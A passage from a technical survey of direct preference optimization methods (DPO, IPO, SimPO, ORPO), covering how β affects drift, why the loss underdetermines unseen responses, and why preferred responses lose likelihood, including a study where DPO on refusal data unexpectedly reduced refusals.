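At the start of training, the margin is zero and the gradient has size β/2. If β is 2t or less, the gradient is already within the tolerance, so in this model, the margin stays at zero. As β increases above 2t, the final margin rises and then falls. Setting its derivative to zero, with v = β/t − 1, gives log v = 1 + 1/v. The solution is v ≈ 3.59, so the margin is largest at β ≈ 4.6t.

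To test the threshold model, Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, using many values of β and the same learning rate. The runs used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves the weights in proportion to the gradient. The table gives each run's results from the epoch with the lowest validation loss, computed with β = 1 so that the runs are comparable. The last row gives the threshold model's values for t = 0.00064, multiplied by a fitted factor of 0.35 because the average pair stays below the theoretical ceiling.

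| β | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence per token | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Mean margin | 16 | 28 | 152 | 75 | 45 | 12 |
| Margin from the fitted model | 0 | 0 | 150 | 94 | 60 | 7 |

Both the KL divergence and the margin peak at an intermediate β, as the model predicts. The model also predicts a range of β where the policy doesn't move, but the results support this less well. At β = 0.001, within that range, the policy drifted slightly farther than at β = 0.02. Updates in this range are weak, but training doesn't stop at a sharp boundary.

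The fit is also not an independent test, because Kruzhilov estimated the tolerance from the same sweep. The model holds only if training reaches the tolerance before the run ends, and with a very small β the run may be too short. The sweep measures drift and how well the policy separates held-out pairs, so it does not show which β gives the best responses.

The most important limit is the optimizer. Language-model training commonly uses Adam or its variant AdamW, which divide each update by a running measure of the gradient's size, so a factor of β in every gradient cancels almost completely. It reappears only if β is so small that the gradients are comparable to the tiny constant the optimizer adds to avoid division by zero. Kruzhilov estimates that Adam hides the effect for β between 0.01 and 0.2, the usual range for DPO. In AdamW runs on UltraFeedback, policies stayed near the reference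 model at β = 0.000001 and below, while a run at β = 0.001 learned normally. The peak at an intermediate β is thus mainly a finding about SGD with a fixed learning rate, and it does not contradict the ordering in the Pythia runs. Another limit is that all the experiments used low-rank adaptation on models of about 3 to 4 billion parameters.

The same analysis shows why loss values are a poor guide when comparing runs with different β. The loss depends only on βm, so a run with half the β and twice the margin has the same loss. Under SGD, halving β and doubling the learning rate can produce such a pair. Kruzhilov tested this on UltraFeedback with β = 0.01 and β = 0.02. After the first epoch, the validation losses never differed by more than 0.005, but one policy had drifted about three times as far as the other. Their win rates on AlpacaEval 2 differed by about 14 percentage points. The match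 is only approximate in general, and the same adjustment left visible differences between the losses on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

Kruzhilov proposes dividing the DPO loss by β and subtracting a constant. This keeps the same optimum but removes β from the front of the gradient. The gradient then never exceeds 1, and the curvature of the loss (how fast the gradient changes with the margin) never exceeds β/4. β now controls only how gradually the gradient fades, while the learning rate controls the size of the updates. The change makes tuning easier to interpret, but in eight pairs of runs with matched learning rates, Kruzhilov found no statistically significant difference from standard DPO on AlpacaEval or on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

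### SimPO and ORPO, which have no reference model

Some direct alignment algorithms leave the reference model out of the loss altogether. Simple preference optimization (SimPO) uses

−log σ(βs⁺ − βs⁻ − γ),

where s⁺ and s⁻ are the average log-probabilities per token of the preferred and rejected responses, and γ is a chosen offset. At s⁺ − s⁻ = γ/β, the sigmoid part of the gradient is still 0.5. The offset therefore keeps the push strong for longer and does not act as a stopping point like IPO's target.

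Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) compares the odds π/(1 − π) of the two responses, again after adjusting for length. The original version starts from a model that has not been separately fine-tuned and adds the standard supervised loss on the preferred response, −log π(y⁺|x). This term pushes the policy toward the preferred responses in the data but doesn't keep it close to any earlier model.

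Gorbatovski and colleagues changed ORPO to make it comparable with the other methods. They fine-tuned the model first, removed the supervised term from the preference stage and multiplied the log-odds by a new coefficient β. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, moving the supervised training into its own stage raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.8% to 24.1%.

Without the supervised term, the main limits on how far ORPO moves the model are the shrinking gradient, the learning rate and the length of the run. The same is true of SimPO, which amounts to DPO with a reference model that gives every response the same probability. A high β therefore affects these methods differently from DPO. In DPO, every pair starts with a margin of zero, and at high β a small change is enough to shrink the gradient. In ORPO and SimPO, a pair that the fine-tuned model ranks wrongly starts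 with a negative margin, and the gradient stays strong until the policy has reversed the ranking. Consistent with this, Gorbatovski and colleagues found that odds-based methods do not start from a KL divergence near zero at high β.

### What remains after careful tuning

Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight methods on the same data, trying at least six values of β and usually several learning rates for each. On Reddit summaries, the tuned versions of DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO all won 90% to 92% of comparisons. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, their scores on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, were 19.0% for DPO, 19.1% for IPO, 21.5% for SimPO and 20.9% for ORPO, each with an uncertainty of about 2 points. So although IPO declined less at a fixed β in the Pythia runs, its best results here were not clearly better.

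IPO's best settings suggest a reason. For the Llama model, the best β was 0.001, which means a target margin of 500 in the convention of Gorbatovski and colleagues. The largest average margin in Kruzhilov's sweep was 152. If margins were similar here, most pairs never came near the target, so it did little to restrain the policy. IPO prevents infinite margins at any β, but tuning β for the best win rate can set the target too high to matter within one epoch.

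The difference was larger between losses that use only the gap between two responses' scores and losses that push each response's score up or down on its own. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the first group (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) all scored higher on ArenaHard than the four methods in the second group, which scored 13.5% to 17.3%. Results were mixed with a 3-billion-parameter model. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pushing scores separately uses some of the model's capacity on shifting all the responses to a prompt together, which leaves less for correcting wrong rankings. Losses in the first group can lower the scores of both responses in a pair, but this did not put them at a disadvantage at their best settings.

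DPO declines with too much drift, but it is less certain that SimPO and ORPO do. Rafailov and colleagues did not include either method in their runs, and scores at each method's best settings don't show what happens beyond them. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' Llama experiments, which tried β values down to 0.05 for both methods, the best β was 1.0 for SimPO and 0.5 for ORPO. Too much drift could explain the worse results at smaller β, but so could noise or a poorly matched learning rate. Neither loss has a finite optimum for a pair with a single label, so there is no clear reason to expect either method to avoid this decline.

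## Why the training loss does not fix the probability of unseen responses

DPO, IPO and SLiC favor different margins on the recorded pairs, but each pair constrains only the relative likelihood of its two responses. A language model can generate an enormous number of other responses to the same prompt, and the loss does not determine how likely each should be. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) calls this problem likelihood underdetermination. It could explain how a policy's responses get worse while its loss improves.

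### Changes that leave the loss the same

Imagine a list of every possible combination of prompt and response. Let ℓ be the vector that holds the log-ratio log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] for each entry. Pair number i then becomes a vector q_i with +1 at the preferred response, −1 at the rejected response and 0 everywhere else. The product q_i · ℓ is the margin of that pair. Stacking these vectors as the rows of a matrix Q gives the margins of all the pairs at once, so the total loss is

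L = Σ_i g(β(Qℓ)_i).

The loss depends on the policy only through Qℓ. If Qu = 0, then Q(ℓ + u) = Qℓ, so adding u to the log-ratios leaves every margin, and therefore the loss, unchanged. The vectors u with this property form the null space of Q, which is vast because Q has far more columns than rows. In the Pythia runs, Q had 92,000 rows, one for each preference pair. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single prompt has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token responses, each with its own column.

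A policy cannot use all of this freedom, because its probabilities must sum to one for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues show that enough freedom remains, with a proposition adapted from Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, a paper on robot control whose method includes DPO as a special case. The proposition has two conditions:

1. The null space of Q contains a nonzero vector that changes only responses in the data.
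2. Every prompt has at least one possible response that is not in the data.

If both conditions hold, the loss has infinitely many minima that place probability on unseen responses. Given a policy that minimizes the loss, we can subtract a positive constant c from the log-probability of every response in the data. This leaves the margins unchanged but shrinks the total probability of these responses by a factor of e^(−c). We can then give the freed probability to an unseen response without changing the margins, because its column in Q contains only zeros. Each value of c gives a different policy with the same loss.

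The first condition holds for any set of pairs, because each row of Q contains one +1 and one −1, so shifting all the responses in the data equally never changes a margin. Rafailov and colleagues describe this condition as the harder one and suggest conflicting preferences as a way to satisfy it. The proof does need conflicting labels, but only because DPO's best margin is infinite without them, which leaves no minimizing policy to start from.

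### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, each with probability 1/3 under the reference model. One rater preferred y₁ to y₂, another preferred y₂ to y₁, and nobody judged y₃. Because the labels are evenly split, the total DPO loss is lowest at m = 0, where y₁ and y₂ have equal probability. The table compares four policies that meet this condition.

| Probabilities of y₁, y₂, y₃ | DPO loss | KL divergence from the reference |
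|---|---|---|
| 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1.386 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1.386 | 0.41 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 1.386 | 0.46 |
| 0.005, 0.005, 0.99 | 1.386 | 1.04 |

For any β, the policy can get arbitrarily close to (0, 0, 1) without changing the loss. At exactly that point, the margin is undefined because it contains the logarithm of zero. IPO also requires only that y₁ and y₂ have equal probability. SLiC requires less, since its total loss is the same for every margin between −1/β and 1/β.

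RLHF would determine a single policy here, because its objective has only one maximum once a reward model has scored all three responses. If the scores are equal, that maximum is the reference model. The score of y₃ would still be a guess, but any shift of probability from the reference model toward y₃ would incur a penalty.

The problem remains even when the labels do not conflict. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) considers a model with a separate parameter for each response and a dataset where each response appears in only one pair. It proves that the DPO loss approaches its minimum whenever the rejected responses' probabilities go to zero and the preferred responses keep a positive probability, however small. Nearly all of the probability can therefore go to responses outside the data. β can change how fast training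 reaches such a policy but does not rule it out.

IPO's finite target does not remove this freedom either. *C2-DPO* (2025) points out that zero loss gives only one equation for the two probabilities in a pair.

### Whether training reaches the bad minima

Training may not reach a bad minimum even if one exists. In the three-response example, training starts at the reference model, which already minimizes the loss. The gradient over the two judgements is zero, so the policy stays there and never moves toward the last row of the table.

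Training can also avoid the bad minima when the gradient is not zero. Suppose the data contain only the judgement that y₁ beats y₂, and a third response, y₃, is unseen. Each response has its own score, and the model exponentiates and normalizes the scores to get probabilities. Gradient descent raises the score of y₁, lowers that of y₂ by the same amount and leaves that of y₃ unchanged. If the scores start equal, then after the first two have each moved by 1, the probabilities of y₁, y₂ and y₃ are 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The probability of the unseen response has fallen from 0.33 to 0.24, and with more training y₁ gets nearly all the probability. So in the simplest version of the setting that Fisch and colleagues analyze, gradient descent reaches a good solution even though bad ones exist.

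A language model, however, uses the same weights for all its responses, so training on one response changes the probabilities of others. Fisch and colleagues study this effect in a bag-of-words model, which draws every token independently from the same distribution. For example, suppose the vocabulary has three equally likely words, "very", "clear" and "vague", and raters prefer "very clear" to "very vague". Both phrases contain "very", so its score does not change. Training raises the score of "clear" and lowers that of "vague" by the same amount, listed in the table as the shift. The losses in the table are for β = 0.1.

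| Shift in the scores | 0 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Probability of "very clear" | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Probability of "very vague" | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| Probability of "clear clear" | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.90 |

The loss falls throughout training, but the preferred phrase gains probability only at first. Almost all the probability ends up on "clear clear", which is not in the data. Fisch and colleagues prove more generally that, in their model, training moves probability from the preferred response toward strings that repeat whichever token most distinguishes that response from the rejected one.

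The shift happens faster when the two responses are similar. Stopping early is therefore a compromise, because a number of steps small enough to protect similar pairs may be too small to learn from pairs that differ more. A real language model is less vulnerable than a bag of words, since it chooses each token based on the previous ones and can make "clear" more likely after "very" without repeating "clear". The example shows that ordinary gradient descent can reach a bad minimum when responses share parameters, but not how often this happens in large models.

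Rafailov and colleagues tested a case somewhat closer to language modeling. They trained a small recurrent neural network, which chooses each step based on the earlier ones, to move through a tree. Each path consists of three choices with three options each, so there are 27 paths, and they could calculate the probability of every one. They first fine-tuned the network on three demonstration paths, then trained it with DPO, IPO or SLiC on a single preference between two of those paths, using β values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

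All three methods moved a substantial share of the probability to paths outside the data, mostly to a few of them. The two paths in the preference pair could lose much of their probability during training. In one DPO run at β = 0.1, the preferred path kept a large share, but the curves were noisy, and three repetitions of the run distributed the probability differently. This variation is evidence that the loss and data do not determine a single policy.

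The experiment shows that the problem can occur without the independent tokens of a bag-of-words model. But Rafailov and colleagues deliberately exaggerated the shortage of data by using only one pair. A language model's training set has thousands of pairs, whose effects may partly cancel or reinforce one another. The paths also have no defined true quality, so the experiment shows that probability moves to unseen paths, but not that those paths are worse. In large models, both responses in a pair often become less likely during training, which fits the same explanation but does not show which responses become more likely.

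### Overestimated values for unseen tokens

Rafailov and colleagues also offer an explanation that follows a response token by token. It treats writing as a series of decisions and assigns a value V to each partial response, based on the rewards that can still follow. With the reference probabilities written separately, this value is

V = β log Σ_t π_ref(t) exp(A(t)/β),

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens t, and A(t) is the reward for adding t plus the value of the longer partial response that results. In reinforcement learning, bootstrapping means calculating one estimate from other estimates. Here the value of a partial response in the training data depends partly on estimates for tokens that never follow it in the data, so errors in those estimates can spread backward.

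Overestimates affect V more when β is small. If β is large, V is close to the average of A(t) under the reference model, but as β shrinks, V approaches the largest A(t). Suppose a familiar token has a reference probability of 0.9 and A = 1, while an unfamiliar token has a reference probability of 0.1 and A overestimated at 2. Then V is 1.25 at β = 0.5, 1.77 at β = 0.1 and 1.98 at β = 0.01, where the overestimate determines V almost entirely.

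The bootstrapping account is more speculative than the null-space argument. DPO does not calculate V during training or use it as a target for other estimates, as some reinforcement learning algorithms do. V is only another way to describe the trained policy. The account predicts the worse results seen at small β in the Pythia runs, but so does the simpler explanation that a small β allows more drift. In the tree experiment, the trends were similar at all three values of β, which gives the account little support.

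### Bringing unseen responses into the loss

Guo and colleagues try to remove the underdetermination directly. They show that the expected DPO loss splits into a term that depends on the preferences and a regularizer that pulls the implicit rewards of different responses together. If the regularizer covered every possible response, it would be zero only when the policy equaled the reference model. In practice, DPO computes it only on the responses in the data, so it cannot constrain the others.

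Their method, proximalized preference optimization (PRO), treats all unseen responses as one combined response, whose probability is one minus the total probability of the labeled responses. For preference pairs, PRO adds artificial ties between this combined response and the labeled ones. With these ties, the loss in the three-response example has only one minimum, where each response has a probability of 1/3.

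The ties are a weaker constraint in a real language model. Labeled responses are a tiny share of all possible text, so the combined response has probability close to one under both the policy and the reference model. The ties can therefore keep the labeled responses from losing too much probability, but they cannot distinguish good unseen responses from bad ones. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this loss of detail and argue that most unseen responses start out too unlikely to matter.

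When Pythia 6.9B was trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with β = 0.1, DPO's win rate fell substantially during training, while PRO's stayed near its first measured value. PRO's advantage was smaller in a second experiment, with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and β tuned for each method. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 20.2%, against 18.4% for DPO, and their unadjusted win rates were almost equal.

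Sun (2026), in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, adds just one unseen response per prompt. It is the reference model's greedy response, which results from choosing the most probable token at every step. Sun abbreviates the method as DPOP, but the same abbreviation also refers to DPO-Positive, an earlier and different method. The loss for DPO with Penalization is

L_DPO + λ · w · L_pen,

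where w = max(0, log π(y⁻|x) − log π(y⁺|x)) and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. L_pen gets smaller as the greedy response becomes less likely. In the best version, it depends on that response's average log-probability per token. The weight w is zero unless the policy gives the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one, and training treats it as a constant when calculating gradients.

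Sun trained two instruction-tuned models on UltraFeedback-style preferences and evaluated them on AlpacaEval 2. The comparison included AlphaDPO, a variant of DPO that adapts the target margin to each pair.

| Method | Llama 3 8B, length-adjusted win rate | Average length | Gemma 2 9B, length-adjusted win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.8% | 1,909 | 66.9% | 1,900 |
| SimPO | 44.0% | 1,763 | 73.1% | 1,754 |
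| AlphaDPO | 41.5% | 1,675 | 74.9% | 1,682 |
| DPO with Penalization | 46.4% | 2,057 | 78.2% | 1,970 |

The improvement depends on the form of the penalty. On Llama, a version that compares the greedy response's probability with the reference model's scored 43.9%, and one that penalizes each token separately scored 41.4%, slightly below plain DPO. Sun also ranked the settings by the same benchmark score reported in the results, which tends to favor a method with more hyperparameters to tune. The fifth-best setting on Llama scored 43.5%, below SimPO, although the five best settings on Gemma all beat every other method.

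These scores do not show that the penalty solves the underdetermination problem. In the three-response example, y₁ and y₂ are equally likely under every policy in the table, so w is zero and the penalty has no effect, even if y₃ is the greedy response. When the penalty is active, it lowers the probability of one unseen response but does not determine which other responses gain that probability. The greedy response may also be a good answer, and Sun leaves distinguishing good greedy responses from harmful ones to future work.

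The weight also depends on length, because a longer response usually has a lower total probability. If the preferred response is much longer than the rejected one, the penalty may stay active even after DPO has widened the margin considerably. Sun reports neither KL divergence nor win rates during training, so it is unclear whether the method delays overoptimization or mainly improves the policy before the decline begins.

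## Why preferred responses can become less likely during training

The DPO loss falls whenever the rejected response's log-probability drops by more than the preferred response's, so the loss can fall while both responses become less likely. The table shows the loss on one pair of responses at β = 0.1 for several changes in the two log-probabilities.

| Change in log-probability of the preferred response | Change for the rejected response | Margin | DPO loss |
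|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| +10 | −10 | 20 | 0.127 |
| −10 | −30 | 20 | 0.127 |
| −50 | −80 | 30 | 0.049 |

The last row has the lowest loss, although the preferred response has lost far more probability there than in any other row.

The logarithm also makes lowering the rejected response's probability more effective than raising the preferred one's, as *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out. If both start at 0.02, raising the preferred response's probability by 0.01 widens the margin by 0.41, while lowering the rejected response's by 0.01 widens it by 0.69.

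This shows that the loss allows the preferred response to fall, but its gradient still pushes that response's log-probability up. The response can fall anyway because both responses depend on the same weights. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the weights. A small step of gradient descent changes the log-probabilities in proportion to

preferred: ‖g⁺‖² − g⁺·g⁻

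rejected: g⁺·g⁻ − ‖g⁻‖².

The preferred response therefore becomes less likely if g⁺·g⁻ is larger than ‖g⁺‖². This requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient to be longer. Suppose the preferred response's gradient has length 1, the rejected response's has length 2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. The preferred response's log-probability then changes by −0.6 and the rejected response's by −2.4, so the margin grows by 1.8 even though both fall. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise finds that similarity between the responses can lower the preferred response's probability. In its experiments, the preferred response's log-probability rose slowly at first and then declined, while the rejected response's fell throughout.

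### Similar responses and likelihood displacement

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses while the loss decreases "likelihood displacement". The paper calls it benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Their simplest experiment used prompts that ask for a one-token answer on whether the model agrees with a given statement. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained each model with DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs, each with a different prompt.

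| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Some tokens that gained probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" with a leading space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

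Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" could make it more likely to answer "Yes". Preferred responses also became less likely with IPO and in models that skipped the supervised stage. This effect does not require long responses, conflicts between training examples or the supervised stage, which were the causes proposed in earlier explanations.

Razin and colleagues explain the result through the vectors the model uses to score tokens. A language model summarizes the text so far in a list of numbers, its hidden embedding, and scores each possible next token by the inner product of this embedding with the token's vector. A DPO step moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If the two tokens have similar meanings, most of what their vectors share cancels, and the remaining difference may point toward a different token's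 vector.

For example, suppose the vectors are (1, 0.2) for "No", (1.2, −0.2) for "Never" and (−1, 0.2) for "Yes", where the first number represents how negative the answer is. The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−0.2, 0.4). Moving the hidden embedding in this direction changes the scores in proportion to −0.12 for "No", −0.32 for "Never" and +0.28 for "Yes". The score for "No" rises relative to the score for "Never", as the loss requires, but the score for "Yes" rises relative to both.

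For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H⁺ be the sum of the hidden embeddings at every position of the preferred response, and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected response. Then

CHES = H⁺·H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖².

The CHES score has the same form as the condition on the gradients above, with hidden embeddings in place of gradients, so a higher score should mean a larger fall in the preferred response's likelihood. The researchers tested this by ranking the preference pairs in UltraFeedback by score, taking five subsets of 512 pairs from across the ranking, and training a separate model on each. The order of the subsets by CHES score exactly matched their order by likelihood displacement. Preferred responses became much less likely in the subsets with high scores and more likely in those with low scores.

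Response length may explain part of the score's success. Hidden embeddings of different responses almost always have a positive inner product, so a long rejected response raises the score. In the highest-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the preferred one.

*Smaug* (Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues, 2024) had earlier proposed a simpler measure of similarity, edit distance. According to Razin and colleagues, it linked the fall in the preferred response's probability to pairs with a low edit distance, where changing a few tokens turns one response into the other. For example, two solutions to an arithmetic problem may differ in a single digit. The tokens before that digit have the same context in both responses, so their probabilities cancel in the loss. The tokens after it are also the same, but DPO raises their probability after the correct digit and lowers it after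 the wrong one.

These two pushes can make the later tokens less likely in both responses. The push on a token's score is proportional to one minus its probability. If the model gives the next token a probability of 0.95 after the correct digit and 0.90 after the wrong one, the upward push is 0.05 and the downward push is 0.10. If the model treats the two contexts almost alike, the net push is about −0.05. The correct digit may gain probability, but a long shared ending can lose more than the digit gains.

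Razin and colleagues found that edit distance did not predict displacement in their UltraFeedback experiments. At almost every level of edit distance, the preferred responses became more likely on average. This is strong evidence against edit distance as a general predictor, but UltraFeedback's responses come from various models, so probably few pairs differ by only one or two tokens. The result is therefore weaker evidence about datasets of nearly identical solutions, where the mechanism should be strongest.

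### Training on refusals can reduce refusals

Razin and colleagues tested whether displacement could do practical harm by training instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B to refuse unsafe requests. For each prompt from SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests, they sampled two responses from the model. A judge model labeled each response as a refusal or not, with refusals preferred over non-refusals. When both responses had the same label, a reward model ranked them.

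DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. The data rewarded only refusal, so a tradeoff between safety and helpfulness does not explain the drop. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so most of the training lowered the probability of one refusal in favor of a very similar one, much like training a model to prefer "No" over "Never".

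When Razin and colleagues removed the similar pairs, keeping only the 5% with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, training no longer reduced refusals. Adding a supervised loss on the preferred responses also prevented the drop, but worked less well. The filtering experiment supports the similarity account more directly than the correlation with CHES scores does, because the researchers changed the data and saw the model's behavior change. However, almost any reasonable filter for this task would tend to keep pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer, so the result does not show that CHES is the best way to find them.

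### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) gives a different explanation of where the probability goes. When gradient descent lowers one token's probability, it reduces that token's score and raises each other token's score in proportion to its own current probability. The most likely of these other tokens therefore gains the most, and after normalization the rest can lose probability. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect.

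The table shows the effect of one large step of this kind on four tokens. The step pushes down the least likely token, D, in one column and the most likely token, A, in the other.

| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

Pushing down D raises A's probability by nine percentage points. D had only one point to lose, so the rest comes from B and C. If the preferred response begins with B, training has made that response less likely. Pushing down A instead raises the probability of every other token, including B. Ren and Sutherland therefore expect more squeezing when the rejected responses come from another model or from people, since the policy is likely to assign them low probability.

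They tested this explanation on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models with up to 1.8 billion, using 5,000 pairs from each of two datasets. For 500 of the training prompts, they also tracked responses that were not in the data, such as rephrased versions of the preferred and rejected responses. The log-probabilities of all these responses fell during DPO. Rephrasings of the preferred response fell more slowly than those of the rejected one, so the model was still learning the preference.

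Ren and Sutherland recorded the model's highest token probability at each position of the preferred response. The sum of these log-probabilities rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. This fits the squeezing effect well, but the top tokens do not form a response that the model would write, because each one follows the text of the preferred response rather than the model's own earlier choices. The measurement shows that the model became more confident in its top choices, but not whether its responses became worse.

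To test the effect on quality, they fine-tuned a model on both the preferred and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones would no longer be improbable. This weakened the squeezing. Before DPO, the model won only 47% of comparisons with a model that had the usual fine-tuning, with ChatGPT as the judge. After both models had four epochs of DPO, it won 69%. With Claude as the judge, the figures were 47% and 60%. The extra fine-tuning also changed the model in other ways, so weaker squeezing is a likely cause of the improvement but not the only possible one.

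Squeezing in this simple form cannot explain the experiments with "No" and "Never". When both responses are single tokens after the same prompt, DPO's upward push on one and downward push on the other cancel out in the scores of all other tokens. Squeezing occurs only where the downward push acts alone, which is usually after the two responses diverge. It also fits less well with the falling refusal rates, because the model itself generated the rejected responses in that case. Similarity between responses and squeezing are best seen as separate mechanisms that can operate in the same run.

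Newer experiments also find signs of squeezing, though mostly in small models. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that in Pythia 410M, probability concentrated on confident outputs while both the preferred and rejected responses became less likely, with the largest drops in regions that were already unlikely. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces much of the displacement to a few outlier tokens whose probability drops sharply, so an average over a response can wrongly suggest a general decline across its tokens. In models that process images and text, *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) links squeezing to rejected responses that are too easy to tell apart from good ones.

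### Whether the fall lowers quality

Rafailov and colleagues argue that a fall in the preferred responses' likelihood is normal. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on those same responses, so they should resemble its own output. If they do, then

average of log[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] ≈ −KL(π_ref ‖ π).

The right-hand side is the negative of the forward KL divergence, which averages over the reference model's responses. It is zero at the start of training and becomes negative as soon as the policy changes, even if the change is an improvement. Suppose a reference model writes good and bad summaries equally often, and training raises the share of good ones to 90%. The forward KL divergence is then 0.51 nats, so the reference model's responses have become less likely on average even though quality has improved.

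In the Pythia runs, Rafailov and colleagues used the fall in the preferred responses' log-probability on held-out data to estimate the forward KL divergence. When they plotted win rate against the square root of this estimate, the win rate rose and then fell, much as it did with reverse KL. They conclude that decreasing likelihoods need not be a problem and are even necessary for improvement.

The curve supports the weaker half of this conclusion, since responses improved while the preferred ones became less likely, but it does not show that the drop in likelihood was necessary. The argument assumes that the preferred responses are a fair sample of what the reference model writes. If the preferred responses in the example were all good summaries, their log-probability would rise by 0.59. Razin and colleagues saw such rises when they trained on pairs with low CHES scores. The new curve uses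 the same win rates as the old one and changes only the measure of drift, so it is not independent evidence of overoptimization.

Some decreases in a preferred response's likelihood may correct an error. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a DPO step raises a response's likelihood if raters prefer it more often than the policy's implicit reward implies. A response that wins 60% of its comparisons can therefore become less likely if the implicit reward gives it a 70% chance of winning.

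Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied how likelihood relates to response quality in larger models. They trained Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, with six settings for each. They then used a reward model to compare the trained models' responses to 433 prompts with those of GPT-3.5 Turbo and other models. Results were best when the preferred responses had intermediate likelihoods rather than the highest ones. A wider gap between the likelihoods of preferred and rejected responses did not guarantee better results, and with DPO and IPO, very wide gaps coincided with a decline in results after about 1,000 steps.

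For both model sizes, a quadratic curve predicted the win probability from the likelihood with about 25% less root-mean-square error than a straight line. An extra parameter always improves the fit somewhat, but this improvement is large enough to suggest real curvature. The evidence is limited because the points include many checkpoints from the same runs, and because the reward model and the prompts are proprietary, so others cannot easily check the scores.

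Shi and colleagues attribute the initial improvement to diversity. As the preferred responses become slightly less likely, the model chooses among more alternatives and, they argue, copes better with new prompts. They propose two signs that this has gone too far:

- With DPO and IPO, the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability among them, first rose and then fell. The turning point often coincided with the peak in win probability.
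- With the hinge loss, entropy kept rising, but the ten most likely tokens together lost probability. The model then drew more often on unlikely tokens, which can lead to errors such as switching languages in the middle of a response.

Squeezing would produce the later fall in entropy, but not the earlier rise or the loss of probability from the top ten tokens. Either squeezing becomes important only late in training, or it depends on the loss function and the model. Shi and colleagues suggest stopping training when the warning signs appear, but showing that the turning points agree does not yet test that rule.

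The effect on quality also depends on the task. The same Command R models answered factual questions better when the likelihood of preferred responses was higher, even though the highest likelihoods did not give the best open-ended responses. An open-ended prompt has many good answers, so probability that leaves one of them may go to another. This is less likely for a factual question, which has few good answers, or for an unsafe request, where the alternative to refusing is often to comply. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) makes the same point about mathematics and reasoning, where several earlier papers found that DPO tends to lower performance. The difference between tasks largely explains why Razin and colleagues found harm while the Pythia and Command R runs showed improvements.

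It remains unclear whether falling likelihood causes any of the later decline in quality or just accompanies it. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, come closest to a direct test on a somewhat newer model. They replaced DPO's KL penalty with one that discourages displacement and trained Llama 3 8B on the Reddit summaries for four epochs. They report less displacement and more resistance to overoptimization than with DPO, but only competitive performance on standard benchmarks. This suggests that displacement affects how badly the policy degrades over a long run more than how good it is at its best. But the new penalty also changes how strongly training restrains each response, so the experiment does not isolate displacement as the cause.

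## Length and other shortcuts in the implicit reward

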